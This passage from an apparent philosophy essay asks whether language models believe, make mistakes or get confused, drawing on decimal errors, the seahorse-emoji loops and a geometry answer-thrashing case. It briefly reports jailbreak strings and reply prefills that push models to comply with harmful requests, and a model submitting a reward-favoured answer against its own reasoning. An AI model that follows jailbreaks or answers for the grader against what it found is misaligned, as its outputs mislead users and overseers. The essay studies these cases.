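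Goldstein considers three replies that a defender of model beliefs could make. One is that the network's probabilities might differ from those he assumes, either because they ignore the logical links between questions or because the network is certain of one answer about each likelihood. He answers that training for accurate prediction works against both. That is persuasive for a network that has only been pre-trained, but Kalai and colleagues note that post-training can make a model's predictions less calibrated. Also, nothing in the architecture seems to prevent a model that reasons in writing from setting out the three views, working out the average, and ending up nearly certain to write "21%".

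Another possible reply is that a network might have coherent beliefs internally even though its outputs are incoherent. Goldstein thinks the internal states that Herrmann and Levinstein look for would still not be beliefs, because in people a belief combines with a desire to produce an action, while a network selects its words by probability alone. He grants that a network could in principle contain something like desires that shape those probabilities, but says its outputs would still be incoherent. Even if he is right, the internal-state reading is still possible, because it does not require the state to be a belief.

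The reply he treats most generously is that the believer might be the conversation rather than the network. His examples put each question in a fresh conversation. Within one conversation, earlier answers are part of the network's input, so a capable model that has already written 30% for A and 40% for B can add them to get 70% for "A or B". Each conversation would then have its own fairly coherent set of beliefs, which would last only as long as the conversation. This fits Chalmers's proposal to tie quasi-agents to conversation threads, but it makes consistency within a thread poor evidence about anything that outlasts the thread. If Kalai and colleagues had asked for the birthday three times in one conversation, DeepSeek might well have repeated 03-07 simply because 03-07 was already in the text.

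## “It made a mistake”: false answers to simple arithmetic

A model that has never come across Kalai's birthday can't work it out, but the arithmetic question "Which is greater, 9.11 or 9.9?" contains all the information needed to answer it. A model that can do much harder mathematics presumably also has the method. Yet Marks and colleagues report that language models sometimes give 9.11 as the answer.

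They also describe a stranger failure, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It was running in a mode in which it writes out some reasoning before it replies, and in that reasoning it restated the sum and concluded that it was correct. But the reply opened with "No" and called the equation incorrect. The next sentence called it correct, and after an apology the reply ended by affirming that 3 + 5 = 8 is true.

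"It made a mistake" is the natural way to describe both failures. It sounds more modest than "it believed" or "it hallucinated", but a speaker who uses it still claims that there was a standard and that something fell short of it. A stone that rolls downhill makes no mistake, wherever it ends up, because it has no standard to meet. To check the claim, we need to know what the standard was and who or what was supposed to meet it.

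### A correct prediction can be a wrong answer

The number 0.999…, with nines that never end, is equal to 1. (One third is 0.333…, and three times that is 0.999….) Many people find this hard to accept. Suppose that 70% of the writers in a training text who discuss the question assert that 0.999… is less than 1, and that nothing in the context reveals which kind of writer comes next. Pre-training penalises a network by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what the writer actually wrote. If the network gives probability q to "less than 1" and the rest to "equal to 1", its average penalty is

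−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A network that gave the falsehood a probability of only 0.1 would be more accurate about the facts, but its average penalty would be about 1.64. Training therefore pushes q towards 0.7, which is exactly the right prediction of what people write.

Suppose a company puts this network behind a chatbot without further training, and people ask it the question. At a temperature of 1, seven answers in ten are false. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which raises the proportion to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. At the lowest temperature, every questioner gets the false answer. "It made a mistake" is therefore true of the product as a source of answers, but false of the network as a predictor of text, because the network predicted perfectly.

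A network can also predict badly when the text it predicts is true. If a group of pupils in a forum thread have all agreed that 0.999… is smaller than 1, a network that is almost certain the next pupil will write "they're equal" has predicted badly, even though the two numbers are equal.

The request also determines whether "9.11 is greater" is wrong. In software versions and manual sections, 9.11 comes after 9.9, so a user who asks which version is newer should get 9.11. A teacher who asks for a pupil's typical wrong answer should get 9.11 too. The answer is a mistake only if the user wants to compare quantities, as most people who type the question without context do.

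### Where a standard could come from

The standard for a mistake can come from the user's request or from the developer's design, since companies build chatbots to give accurate answers. By either standard, a chatbot makes mistakes in the way that a clock is wrong, by failing to do what people want from it. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan asked whether a system could get something wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's wishes.

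Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) starts from the observation that a mere correlation is never false. If the needle of a fuel gauge rises whenever there is liquid in the tank, a raised needle is still a reliable sign of liquid when the tank contains water. The needle misrepresents the situation only if its function is to indicate fuel, and people gave it that function. Dretske was looking for functions that nobody had assigned, so he discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets align the bacteria with the Earth's magnetic field, so they swim north and downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up into that water, where they die.

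The bacterium's magnet has then misrepresented something if its function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, but it has worked correctly if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that natural selection does not settle which function the magnet has in such a simple organism. He thought a definite answer required a creature that can learn, because such a creature can keep learning new cues that trigger the same internal state, and the only thing those cues have in common is the distant thing they indicate.

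Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), gets a definite answer even for the bacterium by considering what uses the signal instead of what produces it. The pull of the magnet helps the bacterium only when it leads to oxygen-free water, so the pull represents oxygen-free water. It doesn't matter how often the signal is right. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers take cover. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because taking cover is useful only when there is danger.

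Pre-training shapes a network by how well it predicts text, so by that standard a network that gives a popular falsehood a probability of 0.7 has done well. In post-training, developers also reinforce accurate replies, and users can rely on a reply only if it is true. On Millikan's account, this further history makes truth the standard for a chatbot's answers, even on questions where nine in ten of its answers are false. "It made a mistake" can then be true regardless of what a particular user or developer had in mind.

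However, the difficulty about the bacterium also arises here. Post-training directly rewards whatever answers human or automated graders accept as accurate. These answers are usually true, so the training history fits both "give true answers" and "give answers that graders accept". The two standards differ when a false answer would have pleased the graders, or when the training labels are wrong, as they appear to have been for one geometry problem. Millikan's approach supports the first standard, because a pleasing but false answer doesn't help the person who relies on it. Dretske's is harder to apply, although a network, unlike the bacterium, has at least learned.

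Any theory of this kind also has an odd consequence. If a random process produced a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one, both would output "9.11 is greater", but only the trained one would have made a mistake. That distinction doesn't help an engineer fix the problem. For most purposes, the best standard for judging whether an output is a mistake is the user's request, together with what the company said its product could do. The theories of Dretske and Millikan matter to someone who wants to know whether the network itself got anything wrong.

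### The author's error or the character's

That last question resembles one about fiction. Marks and colleagues discuss a story character who says that water boils at 50 °C, and they consider three explanations. The author may want the character to be wrong, may be unable to write the character any better, or may have a purpose unrelated to portraying the character, such as using the digits in the book to send readers a coded message. They include the third explanation because it is the only one that would count against their view that a chatbot's behaviour comes largely from the network's attempt to portray the Assistant.

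On the first reading of "9.11 is greater", the network can compare the numbers correctly but portrays an Assistant who gets decimals wrong. One could test this by having the same network continue a mathematics textbook or complete a professor's line in a story. If it gets the comparison right in those settings but wrong as the Assistant, the error comes from the character it is portraying.

Marks and colleagues favour the second reading, that the network's own abilities are limited. This is plausible, but ignorance of how decimals work is too simple an explanation, since they note that the models that fail here are generally good at advanced mathematics. The network may well have one method for decimals and another for version numbers, and apply the wrong one. This is compatible with the second reading, which requires only that the author failed to write the character better, for whatever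 reason.

Ignorance is even less likely in the other case, because the model's reasoning contains the correct sum. Marks and colleagues attribute the "No" to a strong bias towards that word when answering yes/no questions about basic arithmetic, and they mention that Arcuschin and others found similar reversals in several AI assistants. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network represents the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as someone who answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and as someone helpful and knowledgeable. They compare the result to the performance of an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

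The guess is reasonable, but the transcript fits the third reading about as well. Training may have attached "No" to questions of a certain form, in which case the model wasn't portraying anybody when it output the word. The bias toward "No" is easier to test than either explanation of it. If it exists, the model should also tend to output "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 9. That answer would have the same cause as the error, but nobody would look into it because it would be correct.

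The reply may contradict itself partly because of how models produce text. A person who typed the wrong word would probably delete it before anyone else saw it, but once the software has drawn the word "No", the network cannot delete it and has to continue from there. Marks and colleagues note that models sometimes go to great lengths to remain consistent with how a reply begins. If someone starts a model's reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model may go on to help with a request that it would otherwise have refused. In the Haiku reply, the first sentence is consistent with "No", but the second is consistent with the arithmetic.

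### The boy who gave the wrong change

Even for humans, it is unclear what "she got the sum wrong" implies about what she believed. In Dennett's intentional stance, we predict what people will do by assuming that they are rational. A fully rational person believes everything that follows from her other beliefs and never believes a contradiction. But someone who gets a sum wrong has beliefs from which the right answer follows, so the strategy seems unable to account for her mistake.

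In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), Stich presses this objection and quotes Dennett's earlier answers. Dennett wrote that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or had an unusual goal. Perhaps he didn't hear, or doesn't know English. It takes an extreme case for us to give up on treating him as rational and ask how the mechanism works instead. Dennett held that when a person avows something that contradicts his other avowals, "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse".

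Stich replies that this is wrong about what people do. Suppose a neighbour's boy sells you lemonade and gives you two cents too little in change. You assume he isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat you. Stich sees nothing incoherent in that explanation, or in saying that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. If we gave up such explanations, we would also lose much of what we say about excuses, blame and absent-mindedness.

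Dennett replied in the same volume of the journal with *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). Stich seems to be right on the main point. "He got the sum wrong" is an ordinary psychological explanation, and we can give it while still treating the boy as someone who wants to give the right change. Datteri (2026) similarly argues that attributing mental states to a system is independent of attributing rationality to it.

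But we can't tell from Stich's explanation what the boy believed when he handed over the coins. He may have believed that 23 cents was the right amount, or that he was holding 25 cents. He may also have had no definite belief about the amount, in which case there was no exact false belief behind the error. Dennett's view that there is sometimes no correct description of what a person believes is defensible for that last case, even if he was wrong to apply it to errors of reasoning in general.

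Describing the faulty procedure may be more useful for predicting the next error than attributing a belief. If the boy forgets to carry, we can tell in advance which sums he will get wrong and which he will get right. A similar hypothesis about the decimals is that the model compares the digits after the point as if they were whole numbers, and so ranks 11 above 9. It should then wrongly put 8.12 above 8.7 and 3.10 above 3.9, but correctly put 5.8 above 5.3 and 9.90 above 9.11. If it does, the hypothesis is a good one, whether or not we say that the model believes anything about decimals.

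Stich accepts that belief talk has limits. If someone makes a mistake that we can't imagine making ourselves, we start to suspect that he has beliefs or motives we don't know about. If he makes enormous numbers of mistakes and ends up with many bizarre beliefs, we become reluctant to ascribe beliefs to him at all. In one of Stich's examples, Otto's job includes ordering everyone out of the building when a red light flashes. The light flashes, and Otto does nothing. If he said that he had memorised the rule, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to give the order, this would not excuse him, and we would hardly understand what he was telling us.

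The 9.11 error is like the boy's, because children learning decimals make it too. The "No" is more like Otto's failure to give the order, since the model had just written out everything it needed for the right answer.

Stich contrasts Otto with Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to stop an operation that ended in an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning. But nobody could have known this at the time, because the theorem that connects the data to the equation dates from six months after the accident. That is a good defence, and it is relevant when "it made a mistake" is really a complaint about the company. A company that sold a chatbot as a mathematics tutor could not use it, because anyone could have checked which of two decimals is larger before the product went on sale.

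### Mistakes that fit with what someone knows

In *On Certainty*, notes from the last year and a half of his life, Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a line similar to the one between the boy and Otto. Sections 67 to 75 consider people who are wrong about things that one can hardly be wrong about. If a friend suddenly imagined that he had long been living somewhere he had never lived, Wittgenstein would call it a mental disturbance, perhaps a passing one, rather than a mistake. He tentatively suggests, as a question, that the difference is that a mistake has a ground as well as a cause, meaning roughly that it fits in with what the person knows correctly.

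Suppose someone tells you on a Wednesday that it is Tuesday, because she has picked up yesterday's newspaper. She has read the date correctly, and she is right that newspapers print the date. Once you both realize the newspaper is a day old, you can both see how she came to be wrong. The friend's error is not connected in this way to anything he knows.

Dennett reaches a similar conclusion about false beliefs in general. A man who falsely believes there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. Dennett also tells of a biologist who got a telephone call from a man in a bar. The man asked whether rabbits were birds, to settle a bet. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. Dennett doesn't rule out that the man really believed rabbits were birds, but he says we would need to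 hear a bit of a story before accepting it.

It is easy to see what could have led a model to say "9.11 is greater than 9.9". Eleven is greater than nine, version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and among whole numbers the one with more digits is larger. These are all true, and the error is applying one of them where it doesn't belong. If the model's other answers about numbers are mostly right, the error makes sense alongside them, and "mistake" is a good word for it.

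"Mistake" fits less well when the model denies that 3 + 5 = 8. The denial contradicts the line of reasoning just before it, and nothing the model would normally output about numbers supports it. The bias towards "No" is a cause of the denial but hardly a reason for it. The suspicion that a very easy question is a trick may be a reason to check the sum, but not to reject it after checking. Wittgenstein's alternative, "mental disturbance", would be worse, because it suggests illness and perhaps suffering, and the transcript is not evidence of either. It is more accurate to say that the reply began by contradicting the model's own reasoning.

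Some failures are even further from being mistakes. Marks and colleagues describe strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that make a model comply with harmful requests. They doubt that such a string works by making the user seem like someone the Assistant would be more willing to help, and they compare its effect to getting the author of a story drunk. They also mention models that eventually drift into text resembling their training data when asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times. Each of these outputs has a cause, but none looks sensible in light of what the model otherwise gets right. If a user says that the model "made a mistake" by printing a page of unrelated text, the user is saying only that it didn't do what they asked.

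### Slips and errors of knowledge

People also use "mistake" for two kinds of failure that need different remedies. In a slip, someone has the right knowledge but fails to apply it. In an error of knowledge, someone lacks the fact or the method, or has a false one. Stich imagines an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends the spacecraft into a spin. If he knew an asteroid was nearby but forgot to allow for its gravity, that would be a slip, and a checklist would help. If he had learned the wrong formula in training, it would be an error of knowledge, and he would need better lessons because he would set the controls wrongly again the next day.

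The simplest way to tell an error of knowledge from a slip is to ask the same question again in new conversations, because an error of knowledge should return and a slip usually should not. This test can mislead, just as repetition could not prove belief in the birthday case, because at the lowest temperature the software will reproduce a slip every time. Even at higher temperatures, a bias towards "No" would make the same slip common although the network has the right sum.

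Rewording the question helps distinguish a model that lacks a reliable method from one that has a method but failed to use it. One can ask whether a 9.11-metre plank is longer than a 9.9-metre plank, write 9.9 as 9.90, or ask for the difference between the two numbers. If the model gets all of these right and fails only on the original question, it has the method and failed to use it. If it also fails with the planks, it probably lacks a reliable method. For the sum, one could ask "What is 3 + 5?", which removes the chance to answer "No".

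A new wording can also change more than the researcher intended. Asking about planks might suggest a school exercise, and asking about "version 9.11" changes the correct answer. Using many rewordings is therefore safer than using one.

A false answer can depend on the character the network is portraying as well as on the wording of the question. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to do so by switching to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If Bob then guesses the wrong winner of a race, he has made an error of knowledge, even though the network has the right answer. Further questions would not reveal this until one brought Alice back.

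The third test is to ask the model to check its answer. A person who has made a slip will often find it, while a person with the wrong method will repeat the same steps and get the same result. With a chatbot, "Are you sure?" also hints that the answer was wrong, and a model that tends to agree with users may change it without checking. The test therefore has to include correct answers too. Suppose a researcher asks the model to check 100 of its wrong answers and 100 of its right ones. If it changes 80 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, the checking works, and most of the errors were probably slips. If it changes 80 of the wrong answers and 75 of the right ones, it is mostly just agreeing with the user.

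The Haiku reply is unusual because the model corrected itself without any hint from the user. It had the right answer in its reasoning, gave a wrong one in the first word of the reply, and returned to the right one in the second sentence. That is good evidence of a slip. For 9.11, Marks and colleagues report only the wrong answer and the models' general ability in mathematics. That ability makes a slip more likely than it would be for a child still learning decimals, but without the results of rewording and checking, we can't rule out that those models had a false rule about decimals.

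## “It got confused”: the request for a seahorse emoji

Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only one more sentence to get from "No" to the right sum. In 2025, when users asked whether there is a seahorse emoji, several chatbots corrected themselves repeatedly without reaching the right answer. There is no seahorse emoji because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on phones and computers, has never included one. The Unicode Consortium declined the last serious proposal in 2018, according to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026).

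In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, Tangermann collected some of the replies for the news site Futurism. Claude Sonnet 4 answered yes, printed a unicorn, said that it was a unicorn, promised a correction and printed a wave. It then apologised for "the confusion", explained that it doesn't display emojis reliably, and repeated that the seahorse emoji definitely exists. In a long reply, GPT-5 announced its final, true answer, printed another unicorn and added "stop brain". Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first known screenshot to October 2024 and the peak of public interest to about a year later.

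Few readers would object to Tangermann calling the chatbot "confused", but people use that word for at least three different conditions. To tell which one the chatbots were in, we need to know why they produced unicorn emojis.

### How the wrong animal gets printed

After getting strange replies from GPT-5, Claude and other models, Theia Vogel looked for the cause in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Vogel used the logit lens to see which tokens scored highest at a network's middle layers. According to the summary in Spicker's *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers build something that works like "seahorse" combined with "emoji".

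Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation of the next step. The last layer produces a list of numbers, and the output step compares it with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary. To output "hello", the network has to build a list that resembles the stored one for "hello". To output an animal emoji, it can combine the animal with "emoji". This works for a fish because the stored list for the fish emoji is close to "fish" plus "emoji". "Seahorse" plus "emoji" is just as sensible a combination, but there is no seahorse emoji for it to match.

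The comparison multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the effect. In this example, they stand for "sea creature", "like a horse" and "emoji", and the network has built the list (1, 0.9, 2).

| Token | Stored list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.0 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 |
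| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9 |

If these were the only tokens, at a temperature of 1 the fish would get a probability of about 45%, the horse 40% and the word 15%. A seahorse emoji stored as (1, 1, 1) would get the highest score, 3.9, but it doesn't exist, and the probabilities have to add up to 1 without it. The software therefore usually draws a fish or a horse. The near tie between them helps explain why the first wrong animal differs from one reply to the next.

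The fish then becomes part of the input. The network now has to continue a text in which someone promises a seahorse and produces a fish, so "Wait, no" is likely to come next, followed by another attempt. The network builds the same combination as before, which still has no match, and the software produces another animal.

The logit lens supports this account but doesn't prove it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the method to study which language a model reasons in, warns that its readings are suggestive rather than causal. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) adds that the method suits ideas that a single token can identify, and no single token identifies a seahorse emoji. Steering would be a better test. If a researcher replaced the "sea creature" part of the combination with "bird" and the model began printing parrot and owl emojis, that would show that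 the combination causes the output.

By 2026, most leading models no longer began by claiming that a seahorse emoji exists. The website Opper puts a question to several models, shows them one another's answers and lets them vote again. In its poll *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, five of the six models answered no from the start, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The sixth, Kimi K2.5, answered yes, then changed its vote. In another Opper poll, *Is there such thing as a seahorse emoji?*, it still answered yes. The polls show that the false claim had become rare, but they are less direct evidence about the loops, because the models only had to vote, not produce the emoji.

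Older models did worse in the same format. In another Opper poll, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all began by answering yes. Three of them gave Unicode numbers for the emoji, but the numbers belonged to a swan, a bison and a shrimp. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew its number after other models pointed out that it was the shrimp's. In the same round, GPT-4o replaced the swan's number with the shrimp's, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

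### Three ways to be confused

In one sense, people are confused when they mistake one thing for another, as when someone greets a stranger as an old friend. A chatbot that prints a unicorn emoji and then writes that it is a unicorn is not confused in this sense, because it labels the unicorn correctly and there is no seahorse emoji to mistake it for.

The seahorse case comes closest to this sense in Kimi K2.5's explanation for changing its vote, which was that it had confused the 2018 proposal with an approval. That is possible, but another model had just mentioned the declined proposal, so the explanation may have come from that model's answer rather than from whatever produced Kimi's original vote.

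People are also confused when they lose track of their situation, like a patient who wakes from an anaesthetic and doesn't know where she is. Losing track requires having been able to keep track, so this sense presupposes some representation of what is going on. In the shorter seahorse replies, the model does keep track. It names the animal it has just printed, identifies it as the wrong one, and returns to the request. This sense of "confused" fits better as the replies get longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, published a reply that searches for the emoji at a set of GPS coordinates, consults Poseidon, and tries a zebra plus a wave minus the stripes. One could test whether the model has lost track by interrupting such a reply to ask what the user wanted and which emojis it had already tried.

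The third sense of "confused" is wavering between answers, as a witness might waver between two faces in a line-up. The question stays the same, but the favoured answer switches between at least two candidates. A model can also waver between an answer it has computed and one it has memorised. The seahorse replies fit this sense best, at least on the behavioural reading, because they offer a unicorn, a wave and a dragon in answer to one question.

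The wavering, however, is only over which emoji it is. Sonnet 4 never retracted its claim that the emoji exists, and even attributed its failures to the display, although the unicorn and the wave had displayed correctly. If Vogel's account is right, the wavering is also mostly in the output. The network builds roughly the same combination each time, rather than being torn between a unicorn and a dragon, and the output step returns something different.

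A man who is certain that there are scissors in a kitchen drawer pulls out a knife, says "no, that's a knife", and reaches in again. We would usually say that he is wrong about the drawer, not that he is confused. If he were still reaching in after forty tries, we would want a stronger word, because by then he should have begun to doubt that the scissors were there. For most of these replies, "it took the emoji to exist and kept failing to print it" is therefore more accurate than "it got confused". It also lets us predict that the model will print another animal emoji next.

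"It got confused" can also imply that the model felt bewildered, and some outputs encourage that reading. Know Your Meme records a reply in which Gemini called itself a prison for emojis and asked someone to make it stop. Such replies are poor evidence of distress, because networks learn from a great deal of text written by exasperated people, and models can describe themselves falsely. GPT-5 has no brain, and the Claude model that ran the vending business had no navy blazer.

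### Fred and the two big ants

The seahorse replies don't show confusion in the first sense, but language models can be confused in this way about other things. The philosopher Joseph Camp wrote a book about this kind of confusion, *Confusion* (2002). *A new kind of semantics for confusion* (2011), a blog post by someone who took Camp's seminar on the subject, retells the main example. When Fred buys an ant colony, someone tells him that it contains one big ant and many small ones, but it contains two big ants, A and B. Fred calls the big ant "Charley" and goes on to make all kinds of remarks and inferences about Charley.

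Suppose Ant A digs a tunnel in the morning and Ant B eats a crumb in the afternoon. Fred, who watched both, thinks "Charley dug" and "Charley ate", and concludes that Charley did both. It is hard to say whether that conclusion is true, because nothing makes it a thought about Ant A rather than Ant B. Camp holds that confused thoughts like this are neither true nor false. Fred's reasoning can still be good or bad, and Camp develops a logic for judging it that ignores the difference between the two ants.

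Camp argues against the usual assumption that confusion is a kind of ambiguity. If "Charley" were ambiguous, Fred's mistake would be sliding from one meaning to another, like someone who reasons from river banks to savings banks. But a person who uses an ambiguous word can normally say which meaning they intended. Fred couldn't, because he has only one idea of a big ant.

Confusion also involves more than a false belief. Fred falsely believes that the colony has only one big ant, but he could have believed that without being confused. Suppose Ant B had spent its whole life underground, and Fred had given the name "Charley" to the ant he could see. "Charley" would then have been a name for Ant A, and on learning about Ant B, Fred could have kept everything he thought about Charley. The confused Fred has to work out which ant each of his thoughts about Charley came from, and for some he may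 never know. He also doesn't believe that Ant A and Ant B are the same ant, because he would need a separate idea of each to think that.

Camp's central claim is that confusion isn't a mental state. If everything in Fred's head were the same but the colony really did contain a single big ant, he wouldn't be confused. Calling Fred confused is partly a way of saying how we should judge his reasoning. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, compares this with the allowance his friends make for his mismatched socks. They mention the mistake but don't hold it against him, because it is due to colour blindness and not carelessness.

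If Camp is right, examining the network alone could not show that a model is confused in this sense. Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives records for two patients named Maria Lopez and writes one summary, in which a single Maria Lopez has the first patient's allergy and the second patient's broken wrist. A researcher might find one representation of "Maria Lopez" inside the network. But a good network should also have one representation if both records belonged to the same woman, so the researcher also has to find out how many patients there are.

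### When a model mixes up names in a text

A model can also keep two people distinct and still give the wrong name. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies binding, which is how networks connect the things a text mentions. If a text says that Ann loves pie, the network has to bind Ann to pie to answer "Who loves pie?" later.

Earlier research used short lists and found that networks seemed to retrieve names by position. Asked who loves pie, a network would locate the pair containing "pie", say the third, and return the name from that pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that this method works poorly on longer lists. The positional signal for pairs in the middle becomes noisy as the list grows.

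The models make up for this with two other mechanisms, which the researchers call lexical and reflexive. The lexical mechanism uses "pie" to retrieve the name bound to it, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to "Ann". The three mechanisms can favour different names. If the positional signal is a little off, it could favour Bo, who loves soup and comes just after Ann, while the lexical mechanism favours Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a causal model that estimates the network's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

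"It confused Ann with Bo" can therefore mean not only that the answer was wrong, but that the positional signal pointed to the wrong pair and the other two mechanisms failed to outweigh it. This is the kind of claim the internal-state reading requires, and it can be checked. If it is true, errors should be more common in the middle of a long list than at either end, and moving Ann to the start should often fix the answer.

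A network that returns "Bo" for "Ann" is more like a parent who calls one child by the other's name but knows there are two children, so its error isn't Camp's kind of confusion. In the Maria Lopez case, reordering the records would not help much, because the network treats them as being about one person. Giving the patients different names probably would help. An engineer who hears only that the model "confused two people" can't tell which repair to try.

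### Is it enough to say that no token was available?

Spicker argues that the fault lies in the model's vocabulary, and that the model is not confused about seahorses because its knowledge of the world is correct. On this view, it is like a translator who understands a French word with no English equivalent and silently writes the nearest English word. The error could then be described without mental words, by saying that no suitable token was available, so the system printed the nearest one.

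That is a good explanation of the wrong emoji. It shows why the substitutes are usually sea creatures or relatives of the horse, and it predicts that a model will have similar trouble with other plausible emojis that don't exist. Know Your Meme mentions a ChatGPT user who got a similar result by asking about a dragonfly. The wording needs a small correction, because models can spell some emojis with several tokens. No sequence of tokens would spell a seahorse emoji, because the character doesn't exist.

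But these models' first error was the word "Yes". There are tokens for both "Yes" and "No", and the lack of a seahorse emoji is no reason to prefer "Yes", since it makes "No" correct. Spicker's translator is a poor comparison because the French word exists and the emoji doesn't. The models' knowledge of the world was wrong on the point the user asked about.

The models that answered correctly are stronger evidence for the same point. Tangermann found that Google's AI Mode, which runs on a Gemini model, replied in 2025 that there was no such emoji and that many people misremember one. The models in the 2026 polls could not print a seahorse emoji either. Spicker predicts that no amount of factual training will fix the failure, but most of these models avoided it by getting the fact right. "It took the emoji to exist" can explain why some models fail and others don't, but the missing character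 can't, because it is missing for all of them.

The source of the false "Yes" is less certain. Vogel suggests that models may have learned it from the many people who are sure they remember a seahorse emoji, often a small one with a curled tail. Alternatively, models may have generalised from the many other sea animals that have emojis, as people perhaps did too. The dragonfly example slightly favours the second explanation, because false memories of a dragonfly emoji are much less well known, but it is only one screenshot. In *Long time no sea*, Matt Sephton (2026) did find a seahorse among the picture characters of a 1988 Toshiba word processor, where it took the dragon's place in the zodiac. Emojipedia doubts that this machine is the source of everyone's memory, and it is even less likely to be the source of the models' answer.

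Tangermann blames a desire to please the user. This explains the "Yes" less well than either of Vogel's suggestions, because someone who asks whether an emoji exists hasn't said which answer they want. It may better explain the repeated attempts to produce the emoji.

The missing token doesn't explain the corrections either. It would explain why a model prints a fish, but not why the model then writes "wait, that's a fish". Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, whose theory Know Your Meme reports, thinks the corrections are a pattern from the training text, in which people often make a statement and then correct it. This explanation also uses no mental words, and it is probably partly right. But it is incomplete, because the correction has to depend on what came before. There is nothing to correct when a model is asked for a horse and prints one, and the pattern alone doesn't explain how the network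 distinguishes that case from printing a fish in place of a seahorse.

Other research suggests what the missing part might look like. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of two models, Qwen3-4B and R1-32B, that is connected with noticing errors in reasoning. Under the logit lens, its top tokens include "Nope", "Wait" and several Chinese expressions for "but". Strengthening this direction by steering made the models detect more errors in two sets of flawed solutions, and weakening it made them detect fewer. These were reasoning errors, not wrong emojis, so the seahorse replies may not involve the same state. Steering could settle that as well. If weakening the direction made a model print a fish and continue as though it were a seahorse, then "it noticed that the emoji was wrong" would have been true of the original reply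 on the internal-state reading.

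## “It knew the answer but wrote another”: 24 and 48 in a geometry problem

While working on a geometry problem during training, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down the right answer several times but submitted a different one. This case differs from the request for a seahorse emoji, where the model has no right answer to print. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the tests the company ran before releasing the model in February 2026, includes extracts from the model's reasoning on the geometry problem.

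The model was solving for the area S of a triangle. It reached the equation −(1/2)S = −12, and multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first wrote S = 48, with a tick. It then did the multiplication, got 24, confirmed it, and gave its final answer as 48. It then wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." After more wrong answers and more protests, some in capitals, it suggested that a demon had possessed it, proposed to accept 48 and move on, and said it would type 48 because its fingers were possessed. In the solution it submitted, the model multiplied both sides by −2, stated that S = 24, and put 48 in the final answer box.

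Anthropic calls this pattern "answer thrashing". The obvious description, that the model knew the answer but wrote another, claims more than "it made a mistake", because it implies that the model knew the right answer while writing the wrong one.

### How a wrong label can leave the reasoning intact

Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems with a wrong training label. During training, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards attempts based on how their final answers compare with a stored answer, the label. Training then adjusts the network to make the rewarded attempts more likely. For the triangle problem, attempts that ended in 48 received more reward than attempts that ended in 24.

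Suppose the reward was 1 for 48 and 0 for anything else. The average reward on this problem is then the probability that an attempt ends in 48. An attempt that correctly derives 24 and then writes 48 earns the full reward. On thousands of other problems, where the labels are right, valid reasoning tends to earn a reward because it leads to the right answer. A network can therefore do well on all the problems by reasoning validly everywhere and learning one exception, to end this problem with 48. The solution that Opus 4.6 submitted fits this pattern.

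*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a more controlled example of faulty rewards. The researchers trained models to add up chains of decimals, using a checker whose errors depended on a particular phrase. When the phrase was "to the result", the model began writing "add X to the result" at each addition but still got the sums right. When it was "reason step by", the model began to repeat the question instead of answering it. A faulty reward can therefore ruin a model's reasoning or just add a stray habit.

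### What was active inside the network

Anthropic traced the answer "48" back through the network with an attribution graph, the method Lindsey and colleagues had used to find which features influence which. The trace led to a feature that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the network was processing the problem statement, before the model had written any algebra. The 48 therefore cannot have come only from a miscalculation in this attempt.

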